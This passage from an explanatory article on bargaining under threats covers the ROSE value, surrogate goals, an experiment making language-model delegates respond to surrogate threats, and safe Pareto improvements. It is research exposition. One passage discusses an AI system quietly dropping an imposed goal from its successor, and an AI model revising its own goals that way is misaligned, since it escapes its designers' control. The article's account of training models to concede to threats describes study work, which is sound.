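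The post's own suggestion was to change the disagreement point to an outcome in which each party does what is best for itself given what the other does. The parties would then split the gains from agreement evenly. Bob's fallback would be the action worth 4 to him with or without the weapon, so he would get 7 in both cases. Diffractor preferred to let the players coordinate their fallback through a shared random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights, provided that neither gains by disobeying it. Such fallbacks, known as correlated equilibria, are easier to compute than equilibria without a signal. However, many games have a large number of them, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one. It was also unclear how to extend the idea to three or more players, because what a group can get for itself depends on whether everyone else cooperates.

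A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* questioned whether the fallback is any more realistic. Agents who can choose any policy can choose a policy of carrying out their threats, so a target can't dismiss a harmful fallback just because carrying it out would not be in the threatener's interest at the time. The commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what really happens when talks fail, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent.

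### The ROSE value in the simplest case

In September 2022 Diffractor proposed another rule, the ROSE value, which starts from an explicit condition of threat resistance. Under this condition, everyone's payoff must stay the same if every player is given buttons that destroy utility, up to some limit, without reducing the presser's own. This must hold however high the limit is. Otherwise, players would have a reason to build such buttons.

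When only one player has a choice of actions, as in the example, five conditions are enough to determine the split:

1. Each player gets at least as much as they can guarantee themselves.
2. Adding or removing a redundant action changes nothing.
3. The total is as large as possible.
4. Bob never loses by gaining an action.
5. Buttons that destroy Alice's utility or Bob's own change nothing.

Together, these conditions imply that Bob gets the most he could get by pursuing his own interest, and Alice gets the rest. In the example, Bob takes the action that is worth 9 to Alice and she pays him 3, which leaves Bob with 4 and Alice with 6, whether or not the harmful action is available. The fourth condition had to be dropped in the general case, but it is easier to defend here because Alice can only pay and has no other actions that would let her exploit Bob's new options.

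The proof constructs the game in stages.

- Begin with a game in which Bob has only two actions. One is a new button worth 6 to Alice and 4 to him, and the other is his original action worth 9 to her and 1 to him. Alice is sure of at least 6, Bob can guarantee himself 4, and the largest total is 10. The split must therefore be 6 and 4.
- Next, let Bob destroy any amount of Alice's utility or his own. By threat resistance, the split stays at 6 and 4.
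- Add Bob's remaining original actions, worth (0, 4) and (−20, 0), with Alice's payoff first. He could already produce either result by pressing the new button and destroying some utility, so these actions are redundant and the split doesn't change.
- Finally, remove the new button and the power to destroy. Bob has lost actions, so he gets at most 4. He can still guarantee himself 4 with one of his original actions, so he gets exactly 4. The largest total is still 10, which leaves 6 for Alice.

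Bob now has exactly the three actions he had in the original game, so the split there must be 6 and 4.

Bob gets none of the gain from cooperating, which may seem harsh. An even split that starts from his favourite action would give him 7, and acquiring the weapon would not raise that. But this split is sensitive to small changes in his options. Suppose he gains an action worth 5 to Alice and 4.2 to him. This becomes the new fallback, which leaves only 0.8 to share, and Bob's payoff falls from 7 to 4.6. He would do better to hide the new action, even though both of them prefer it to his old favourite. If instead the weapon earned him 4.2, it would become the fallback and raise his payoff to 17.1.

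| Action added to Bob's original two (Alice, Bob) | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | Even split from Bob's favourite action | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 6, 4 |
| −20, 0 | −5, 15 | 3, 7 | 6, 4 |
| −20, 4.2 | −7.1, 17.1 | −7.1, 17.1 | 5.8, 4.2 |
| 5, 4.2 | 3, 7 | 5.4, 4.6 | 5.8, 4.2 |

Under ROSE, a small change in what an action is worth to Bob changes the split only slightly. If harming Alice benefits him a little more than his best alternative, she compensates him only for that small difference when he refrains.

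### When both players can act

The general rule imagines that one of the players moves first. This player commits to an action, which may be a random mixture, and expects the other to reply in its own interest. The first mover can then pay the other just enough to choose the reply that maximises their total instead, and keep everything that is left. Let E₁ be the most that player 1 can keep by moving first:

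Each action by player 1 has a value equal to the largest total payoff that a reply can produce, minus the most that player 2 can get for itself by replying. E₁ is the maximum of these values over player 1's actions.

E₂ is the same quantity with the players exchanged, and M is the largest total in the whole game. If player 1 moves first, player 2 offers it E₁ for helping to reach M and keeps M − E₁. The ROSE value averages the two possible orders, which gives

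player 1: (M + E₁ − E₂) / 2,

player 2: (M + E₂ − E₁) / 2.

In the example of Alice and Bob, E is 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob, so both orders lead to the same split. With the hot-dog vendors, the order matters. If the first vendor commits to the beach, the largest total is $680, but the second could earn $100 by going there too, so the first can keep $580. If the second vendor commits to the beach, the largest total is $440, but the first could earn $300 by going there too, so the second keeps $140. Averaging the two orders gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120, compared with $440 and $240 under CoCo.

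The difference comes from how much the first vendor pays the second to stay out of the way. By going to the beach instead of the airport, the second vendor would gain $20 and cost the first $300. The first vendor pays $160 to prevent this under CoCo but only $40 under ROSE.

Under this formula, player 1 also gains nothing from a weapon that harms player 2 without reducing player 1's own payoff. If player 1 commits to using it, the largest total payoff and the most that player 2 can get by replying both fall by the amount of harm done. The difference between them stays the same, so player 1 can't extract any more.

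Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers leads to the same figures in a different way. Suppose the first vendor thinks a fair split is $580 for itself and $100 for the second, the second thinks it is $540 and $140, and each prevents the other from getting more than it thinks is fair. They end up with $540 and $100. They can then agree to split the remaining $40 equally, which gives the ROSE value.

The player who moves second can see the probabilities in the first player's mixed strategy but not the action drawn from it. A guessing game suggested by Alex Mennen shows why the action must be hidden. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't, but she can also pass and win 0.5. If the second mover could see the other's coin, Alice would win 0.5 when moving first and 1 when moving second. Bob would lose 0.75 on average across the two orders, although he can limit his expected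 loss to 0.5 by tossing his coin if Alice can't see the result.

### More than two players

Diffractor first tried to extend the rule with the Shapley value, the standard way to divide what a group produces. Each player receives the average of what they would add by joining the group, taken over every order in which the players could join. To find what a group is worth on its own, the method treats the group and everyone outside it as two large players.

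This failed in a surprising way. Suppose a house contains a bomb that will explode unless somebody puts a dollar in it. The model treats the bomb as a player with a payoff of −1 if it doesn't explode and 0 if it does. The housemates have much more than a dollar at stake, so any group that includes both the bomb and a housemate would prevent the explosion. The bomb therefore makes almost every group it joins worse off by 1, because the group bears the cost of preventing the explosion. Its Shapley value is only slightly above −1, but it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so nobody pays the dollar and the house blows up.

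Diffractor's solution puts all the players in a random order and lets each extract as much as they can, after allowing for what they must pay later players to go along. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is each player's average payoff over every possible order. Every player gets at least what they can guarantee themselves and at most what they could get in the original game without payments. For the bomb, both limits are 0, so the housemates pay the dollar. Diffractor also proved that the total payoff is as large as possible, that players in identical positions get the same amount, and that adding buttons that destroy utility changes nothing.

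These results assume, as Kalai and Kalai do, that players can pay each other and value money linearly. Diffractor proposed a way to extend the rule to games without money, but did not prove that the extended rule always produces a solution.

### Conditional threats

Threat resistance protects players against harm that is the same whatever they do. But most threats depend on how the target responds, and ROSE still rewards some of them.

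Suppose a landowner can keep a field to herself or share it with a neighbour. Keeping it is worth 10 to her, while sharing it is worth 6 to her and 3 to him. If the neighbour has no actions, the ROSE value gives her 10 and him nothing. He still gets nothing if he can destroy 20 of her utility whatever she does. But suppose he can set a trap that wipes out the field's value only if she keeps it to herself. If he moves first and sets the trap, her best reply is to share. Sharing produces a total of 9, of which she gets 6, so he can extract 3. If she moves first, she still gets 10. Averaging the two orders gives her 8.5 and him 1.5.

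A trap that did ten times as much damage would earn him no more, because his payment depends on what he gains from her compliance. This limits the incentive to build terrible weapons, but threats can still be profitable. Diffractor suggested that if both sides had highly effective conditional threats, the result would be close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their way completely.

Ruling out conditional threats is difficult because they have the same form as conditional rewards. A commenter gave the example of a householder who will defend her gold if a thief tries to steal it. This is also a conditional threat, but nobody would want a bargaining rule that let the thief ignore it. Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but did not describe the rule and said much work remained.

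Another commenter complained of the same difficulty with ordinary prices. Suppose a baker has made a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. Since he has no use for it, under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. The commenter noted that the baker could avoid this loss by phoning Alice before he bakes. He can still save the dollar then, so she would have to promise him $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she would have to promise $2.02, to be paid only if she wants it.

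The baker can also recover his costs if he can commit to handing over the loaf only when Alice pays a price he has named. Suppose the loaf is worth $3 to her. If he moves first, he can ask for almost the whole $3, and if she moves first, she can refuse to pay anything. The average price is $1.50. But the baker uses this power in the same way as the neighbour uses the trap, by making Alice's payoff depend on whether she complies. Refusing the neighbour, unlike refusing the baker, leaves Alice worse off than if the two had never met, but the formula contains no such baseline.

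### More than one ROSE point

When the parties can't pay each other and must agree on one of several deals, making a breakdown worse for one side generally doesn't change the result under ROSE. The disagreement point matters only when it limits how much a party can demand before the other walks away. In the earlier example of two parties dividing one unit, a threat with h = 0.6 and c = 0.2 raised the threatener's share under the Nash solution from 0.5 to 0.7. If they can only divide the unit and make no other payments, ROSE keeps the split even. Both parties also do at least as well under ROSE as they would on average by tossing a coin and giving the winner its favourite deal, subject to the same limit on demands. The Nash solution doesn't guarantee this.

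One bargaining problem can have several ROSE points that favour different parties. Diffractor proposed that the parties apply the rule again to the choice between these points. Each round would give them a better outcome to fall back on, so they would soon be arguing over very little. A commenter replied that the parties might never reach full agreement, and that one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything the others had left to gain. Another doubted that bargaining again would narrow the choice at all. Diffractor had not proved that it would, but argued that players can at least make sure an obstinate player gains nothing from such behaviour.

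### Why both sides have to adopt the rule

In the simplest case, the proof shows that ROSE follows from five conditions on a fair outcome, but it does not show that self-interested agents would choose to bargain this way. Diffractor acknowledged having no derivation of ROSE from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. Even for two players who can both act, the available proof of uniqueness relies on conditions that Diffractor did not find obvious enough to be satisfying.

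The theory also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. Kalai and Kalai extended their rule to some games with private information, but Diffractor left the corresponding extension of ROSE open. This gap is serious because private information is one of the main reasons threateners carry out threats.

Even a perfect rule would give little protection against a party that used a different one. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sees an advantage in safe Pareto improvements because they do not require agents to coordinate on what counts as a fair deal, as classic bargaining solutions do. If Alice follows ROSE and Bob follows CoCo, she expects to keep 6 and he expects 15, although there are only 10 to share. Like Kokotajlo's two AI systems, they have different theories of fairness. If Bob has committed to using the weapon unless he gets 15, and Alice has committed to paying no more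 than 3, she loses 20 and he gains nothing.

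## Surrogate goals that draw threats toward something harmless

A threatener may still carry out a threat against a target that refuses threats or follows a fair bargaining rule. A surrogate goal makes that outcome less harmful. The target gives its delegate an extra goal that the target doesn't care about, and the delegate defends it as it defends the target's real goals. A threatener can then threaten the surrogate goal instead. If the delegate refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing it values.

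### How the deflection works

Suppose the target in the worked example bargains through a delegate. Carrying out the default threat, which is against property the target really values, would cost the threatener 2 and the target 30. The target instructs the delegate to treat the prospect of the threatener burning 2 of its own money exactly as it treats the default threat. The threatener can now demand 10 and threaten to burn 2 of its own money if the delegate refuses. Most people would ignore this surrogate threat, but this delegate is as likely to pay as it would be under the default threat.

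If the delegate concedes with probability 0.6, the two threats compare as follows.

| Expected result at q = 0.6 | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Target's loss from concessions | 6 | 6 |
| Target's loss from threats carried out | 12 | 0 |
| Target's total loss | 18 | 6 |

The surrogate goal leaves the threatener's expected payoff at 5.2 and cuts the target's expected loss by two thirds. The only remaining waste is the money the threatener sometimes burns.

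But the target still pays 10 in 60% of cases. A surrogate goal protects it from the harm of carried-out threats but not from extortion, and a threatener can use what it extorts to become more powerful. The benefit also shrinks as the delegate concedes more often. At q = 0.9, the target's expected loss falls only from 12 to 9, and if the delegate always concedes, the target gains nothing.

With equal costs, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat and may make the default threat anyway. The target can make the surrogate threat more attractive by having the delegate respond in the same way to a slightly cheaper one. If burning 1.9 is enough, the threatener expects 5.24 from the surrogate threat, compared with 5.2 from the default threat. The delegate can also concede less often to default threats. If it concedes to them only half the time, the threatener expects 4 from them.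 But *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of changing the response to default threats. A threatener may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, and the changed response then applies to its default threat. In the example, the target's expected loss from such a threat would rise from 18 to 20.

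### Origins, and why a delegate might delete the goal

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The term comes from a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined Alice, who wants money but cares more about survival, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore adopts the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. If she cares enough about this, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead.

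Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently while thinking about outcomes worse than extinction. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he considered an AI system that contains an exact description of human values, V. A tiny error that reversed the sign of V would make the system pursue the worst outcome humans can imagine, and an extortionist could use V to find the most effective threat. One apparent solution is to have the system maximise V + W, where W treats a piece of paper bearing a particular meaningless code as the worst thing that could exist. A system with its sign reversed would then fill the universe with such paper, and an extortionist would threaten to produce some.

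Yudkowsky concluded that this wouldn't work. The system could see that nobody would make the paper except to influence a system that cares about it, so it could prevent the paper from existing by leaving W out of its successor's goals. Baumann noted that an agent might also repeat the trick. Alice now really cares about platinum spheres, so she has a reason to adopt yet another surrogate goal to protect herself from threats to make them.

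Yudkowsky suggested choosing an event that nobody minds but that would happen at least once if the system did nothing. The system would then have a reason to keep W, because a successor without W would let the event happen. However, the system would have to spend some effort preventing the event, which would have to be easy to prevent, or the system might neglect V.

Baumann thought that the agent could instead commit to keeping its new goals, for example by valuing their preservation for its own sake. He acknowledged that it isn't clear how to do this, since an agent that can never change its goals can't change them even if someone later discovers a good reason to. The problem may not arise for an updateless agent, which doesn't have to care about platinum spheres at all. It will take threats to make the spheres seriously if doing so is part of the best policy for protecting its real goals.

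Yudkowsky preferred to avoid the problem by never giving an early AI system a complete description of human values, particularly of what people consider worse than death. A system that lacks this information can't reveal it to an extortionist, and reversing its goals wouldn't produce those outcomes.

### Choosing what the delegate should defend

A surrogate goal should not interfere with the delegate's ordinary work. A delegate that hates to see money burned might waste its principal's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann chose a very specific sphere because such objects almost never occur, so Alice can ignore them unless somebody threatens to make one. A more elegant solution is to have the goal apply only once someone makes a threat, so that the delegate objects to a sphere only if a threatener made it. The delegate would then need a reliable way to tell threats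 from trade, which is as hard as it is for a target that refuses threats.

The surrogate goal should also be independent of the real ones. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could attack both goals by threatening to kill her. Even with an independent goal, he might threaten both to kill her and to make a sphere if he wanted the largest possible threat. Baumann suggested making Alice's dislike grow without limit as the sphere gets larger. Bob could then increase the pressure by threatening a larger sphere and would have no need to threaten her life.

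Baumann's most demanding condition is that a surrogate goal should be threatener-neutral, meaning that it doesn't change how much threateners expect to gain from making threats. If it reduces that gain, threateners have a reason to punish targets who adopt surrogate goals, and they would do so by attacking the real goals. The target will face more threats and lose more through concessions if the surrogate goal increases the gain. For example, Bob might find a threat to make a sphere more attractive than a death threat simply because it is legal.

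Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change and costs differ between threateners. For example, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, and other uses of platinum could make them expensive. Baumann therefore proposed a rule that picks a surrogate goal for each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the real goal. Burning money makes this simpler, since the threatener can choose any amount. The delegate still has to work out how much the default threat would have cost the threatener, including any legal risk and damage to reputation.

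Some consequences of a threat have no obvious equivalent under a surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann gave the example of a fighter who claims to dislike a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch might knock the fighter unconscious and end the fight, but a tap could not, so the fighter would have to behave convincingly as though it had.

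Choosing a surrogate goal becomes harder when many people adopt them. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. But if each of them has a different surrogate goal, a surrogate threat puts pressure on only one person, and Bob may prefer the death threat. If they all share one surrogate goal with strangers, they may face threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else. Baumann suggested matching surrogate goals to real goals so that people with similar real goals have similar surrogates. Everyone would have to coordinate on this matching, and some would have an incentive to depart from it. They might, for example, choose an unusual surrogate goal in the hope that few threateners would target it.

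Baumann also considered giving the delegate a surrogate goal of preventing something that its principal would welcome. A threatener who carried out its threat would then do the principal a favour. He thought this version was particularly brittle, because the delegate would work against its principal's interests whenever it defended the goal. A dormant goal might limit the damage.

### Convincing the threatener

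Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes Alice cares about. If he thinks the sphere is a trick, he will threaten her life instead. Alice still cares about her life and will respond as she would have without the surrogate goal, so she is no worse off for having it, provided she hasn't also made herself less willing to concede to default threats.

Alice could try pretending to have the goal instead of adopting it. If Bob believed her, he would threaten to make the sphere, and she could refuse and lose nothing. Bob knows this, so he has good reason to doubt anyone who announces such a goal. A person who has sincerely adopted one, however, has reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of it can use it to extort money from her. Baumann concluded that it is easier to announce a change of goals before making it. An AI system could also have its surrogate goal from the start.

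People usually infer what others value from what they do. If someone takes care to avoid death, we infer that they want to live. But a well-designed surrogate goal has almost no effect on behaviour until someone makes a threat, so an observer sees no sign of it. Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent could make the goal more credible by visibly spending resources on it, but would then waste those resources. Yudkowsky's repair also wastes resources, though it might make the goal easier to notice.

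Threateners may also rely on what they know about people in general. An attacker assumes that a punch in the face will hurt because it hurts everybody, and does not check each opponent for unusual preferences. Baumann thought this might partly explain why surrogate goals are rare among humans. A large part of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate goal before threateners took it seriously. He suggested that strong reactions to burning flags or holy books might be an example, with the flag standing in for the country's success, but considered this debatable.

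AI systems might find it easier to prove what they care about. A threatener could run an accurate simulation of the other side's delegate, or examine it directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists abilities that AI systems might develop, including training for a surrogate goal and tools that verify commitments by examining a system's internal workings. No one knows whether such tools will be good enough, and both the threatener and the target need to trust them.

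### What the target and threatener don't know

Even a fully credible surrogate goal will fail to attract threats if the threatener finds the default threat cheaper. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled a threatener who knows what it would cost to carry out each threat, facing a target who does not. Let T be the target's loss from the default threat. The threatener gets θ₀ from carrying out the default threat and θₛ from carrying out the surrogate threat, and both numbers are usually negative. It threatens the surrogate goal whenever θₛ is greater than θ₀. If p is the probability that it carries out its threat, the surrogate goal improves the target's expected payoff by

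p × T × P(θₛ > θ₀).

Adopting a surrogate goal weakens the target's bargaining position. Under the Nash solution, the threatener receives half a unit more for each unit by which a fully believed surrogate threat is cheaper than the default threat. The target's expected loss is half the average of θₛ − θ₀, with the difference set to zero when the default threat is cheaper.

Baumann illustrated the tradeoff by giving θ₀ and θₛ normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Carrying out the surrogate threat is better for the threatener by μ on average. His formulas give these results for a fully believed threat.

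| Average advantage of the surrogate threat, μ | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Target's expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If the target knew the threatener's costs, it could attract every threat by making the surrogate slightly less costly to threaten. When it doesn't know them, a surrogate that is equally costly on average deflects only half of the threats, and the target must give up more bargaining power to deflect the rest. The target can still gain overall. In the worked example at q = 0.6, it expects to lose 12 from default threats carried out. A surrogate goal with μ = 2 would prevent about 11 of that loss and add a loss of about 1, if the threatener's costs vary on the scale in the table. However, the target could lose more than it gains if the default threat would do little harm.

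The threatener may also be uncertain about the target. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) uses X for a goal's vulnerability to threats, which depends on how much the target cares about the goal, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat and how third parties would react. The threatener has an estimate of X for each goal and a utility function U, which gives its benefit from threatening a goal with a given vulnerability. It threatens the surrogate goal only if the expected value of U(X) is higher for that goal than for the real one.

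If U rises in proportion to X, the surrogate goal only has to be slightly more vulnerable on average. But a threatener who badly wants to avoid threatening something the target doesn't care about will require much more. Baumann represented such caution by U = 1 − 1/X, and assumed that the threatener's estimates follow lognormal distributions, whose logarithms have mean m and variance s². It then chooses the surrogate goal only if

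mₛ − sₛ²/2 > m₀ − s₀²/2,

where the subscripts stand for the surrogate and original goals.

Suppose the threatener knows that the real goal has a vulnerability of exactly 1, but is unsure about the surrogate goal, with sₛ = 1. The surrogate's average vulnerability must be above 2.7 to attract the threat. With sₛ = 2, it must be above 54. This situation is plausible because everyone knows that people want to live, but few know how seriously a delegate takes platinum spheres. The target would have to make its surrogate extremely vulnerable, which might not be possible and would lose it a lot of bargaining power.

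Baumann was unsure whether real threateners are this cautious. A threatener who likes gambles might even accept a surrogate goal that is less vulnerable on average, because it might turn out to be very vulnerable. But in the model, better evidence about the delegate can help the target more than a more generous surrogate, because it reduces sₛ, which makes a cautious threatener switch without making extortion more profitable.

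### Changing only the response to threats

The delegate only has to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to default ones, whether or not it cares about the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* calls such a policy concession-equivalent. For any demand, the delegate is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. This small difference gives the threatener a reason to choose the surrogate threat.

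A concession-equivalent delegate has no reason to campaign against burning banknotes, because its policy affects only how it responds to threats. It has no extra goal to delete, but it still needs to stick to the policy when it realises that the threatened act is harmless. The threatener also needs evidence that the delegate will do so.

Lowering the cost of the surrogate threat further can compensate the threatener for any remaining doubt that the delegate will respond to it. The agenda defines a cost ratio, α, so that the delegate treats a surrogate threat like a default threat that costs α times as much to carry out. In the worked example, the default threat costs 2, so an equivalent surrogate threat costs 2/α. Suppose the delegate concedes to either threat with probability 0.6, but the threatener thinks there is a 5% chance that the delegate will ignore surrogate threats. If the surrogate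 threat also costs 2, the threatener expects about 4.8 from it and 5.2 from the default threat, so it prefers the default. It will switch only if the surrogate threat costs less than about 1.16, which requires a cost ratio above about 1.7.

The required ratio rises quickly with doubt, reaching about 4.6 when the threatener thinks there is a 10% chance that the delegate will ignore surrogate threats. Above about 13%, no ratio is high enough, because even a free surrogate threat would gain the threatener less than the default one. Compensation can therefore make up for only small doubts, and the delegate must still be credible. Compensation also makes threats more profitable once the threatener discovers that the delegate is sincere.

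Baumann advised adopting a surrogate goal before trying any measure that makes threats less profitable, so that any punishment for that measure would fall on the surrogate. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers suggest that a surrogate goal may work only if the delegate has it before making any other commitments about bargaining. A delegate that already cares about the surrogate goal has something to lose if bargaining fails, whereas a principal who fixes the demands first, knowing that conflict will be harmless, may demand more.

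### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a policy. They chose burning money as the surrogate threat and wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, checking and correcting them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

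The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat the burning of a threatener's money like the same amount spent on harming the user. It includes examples of surrogate threats, other threats and situations without threats.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding default threat in a separate conversation. In a third conversation, it responds to the rewritten scenario.
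- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation.** This follows the same steps, but the researchers first train the model to do the rewriting, using pairs of surrogate and default threats.
- **End-to-end fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model directly on surrogate threats, paired with responses suitable for the default threats. They also train it to keep its usual responses to default threats and to refuse pointless ones.

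The scaffolding methods use separate conversations because a model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat may see that no real harm will follow and refuse. In the third step, the model sees only the rewritten threat, so if it detected and translated the threat correctly in the earlier steps, it must respond just as it would to a default threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and recorded how often the model conceded. They then squared the difference between its probability of conceding to the surrogate threat with the method in place and its original probability of conceding to the default threat, and averaged the results across scenarios. Random variation would make this average too high. If a model's true probability were 1/2 in both cases, for example, two sets of 20 samples would produce an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about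 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the random variation. The corrected figure is right on average but can be negative when the true difference is small. A true squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

End-to-end fine-tuning matched the original responses best, three-step scaffolding was a close second, and prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to default threats almost unchanged and did not generally make models more willing to concede to pointless threats. Prompting changed responses to default threats considerably and had inconsistent effects on responses to pointless ones.

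Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for the kind of interference that worried Baumann. They generated 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. Someone plans to burn the money in 266 of them, and it might burn by accident in the other 950. The delegate should act as it would without a surrogate goal, which may still mean saving the money. The table gives the approximate change in the probability that the model tries to prevent the burning.

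| Method | Match with original responses to threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

Fine-tuning made the model respond correctly to threats, but it changed the model's other behaviour more than scaffolding did. A scaffolded model first checks for a surrogate threat and, if it detects none, handles the scenario as usual. Scaffolding and fine-tuning did little or no harm to scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but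 it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

The researchers favoured the three-step method overall. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite a harmless threat as a harmful one and produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 was the only model they fine-tuned, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would beat scaffolding in a stronger model. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own responses to default threats than from GPT-4's.

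The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Newer models may translate threats more accurately, but that wouldn't show that they understand the policy's purpose. In April 2026, CLR researchers reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, the broader class that includes surrogate goals, even when given substantial background material.

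The models were also willing to concede partly because the researchers prompted them to be. In early tests, some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made matching responses trivial because they would have treated default and surrogate threats alike. Other models conceded to pointless threats as often as to default ones. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt telling models that it is sometimes rational to concede, with examples of threats to take seriously and threats to ignore. The experiment shows that a model can transfer this prompted behaviour to surrogate threats, but it does not show that the behaviour was a sensible response to threats.

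Real disputes would also be harder to translate. The models could only concede or refuse, and every surrogate threat had one clear equivalent. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could also run positive advertisements to limit the damage, and it isn't clear what the corresponding response would be if the threatener proposed to burn money. A default threat might also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat would not.

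Above all, the experiment did not test whether threateners would switch to surrogate threats. The researchers wrote the threats themselves and made both versions equally costly, so no threatener had to choose a threat, estimate its cost or decide whether to believe the delegate. They suggested that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract from a delegate with each kind of threat. An experiment would also have to let those agents choose which goal to threaten to test whether the surrogate goal deflects threats.

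## Safe Pareto improvements and what they guarantee

A surrogate goal changes how one party bargains, and it works only if the threatener chooses to threaten that goal. Two parties who can coordinate their delegates' instructions in advance can go further and make conflict itself less damaging. But each will accept only changes that don't weaken its own position, and they may disagree about how the bargaining would otherwise have gone. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids that dispute by leaving every party at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone. A surrogate goal is roughly an SPI in which only the target changes its delegate's instructions.

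### Delegates whose choices nobody can predict

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) models principals who send delegates to play a game. The principals trust their delegates to play well but can't predict what they will do. Many games have several equilibria, combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. There is no generally accepted way to tell which equilibrium skilled players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all, so the principals don't try to assign probabilities to the outcomes.

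By default, each principal tells its delegate to play the game as it stands. The principals can instead agree to forbid some actions and have the delegates act as if the outcomes had different payoffs, for example by paying them according to an altered payoff table. Each delegate can see the other's instructions and must follow its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates' interests don't conflict with those of their principals.

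Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ a version with the same or fewer actions and possibly different payoffs. Π(Γ) is the outcome the delegates would reach in Γ, and u gives the principals' real payoffs. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every principal,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The altered payoffs influence the delegates' choices, but under the definition, both outcomes are judged by what the principals really value. An SPI is strict if at least one principal has some chance of doing better.

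### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia discover oil in the desert between them. With an army, a country can either invade the desert or leave it to the other country and defend only its own territory. Without an army, it can either send its leader to claim the desert or abstain. A country with an army can overrun one without. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

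| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia invades | Bobbesia defends | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invade | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Defend | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Claim | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Abstain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so the delegates will choose between invading and defending. This leaves them in a game like Chicken. Each wants to invade if the other will only defend, but if both invade, they fight a devastating war.

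Under the SPI, both countries forbid their delegates to raise an army, which leaves only claiming and abstaining. They also tell the delegates to treat two rival claims as if they were worth −3 to each country, like a war, although they are really worth 1. The delegates now face the same payoffs as in the choice between invading and defending, with different names for the actions. If they play both games in the same way, each outcome of one game has a counterpart in the other.

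| By default, the delegates would | Payoffs | Under the SPI, they | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invade | −3, −3 | Both claim | 1, 1 |
| Invade, defend | 2, 0 | Claim, abstain | 2, 0 |
| Defend, invade | 0, 2 | Abstain, claim | 0, 2 |
| Both defend | 1, 1 | Both abstain | 1, 1 |

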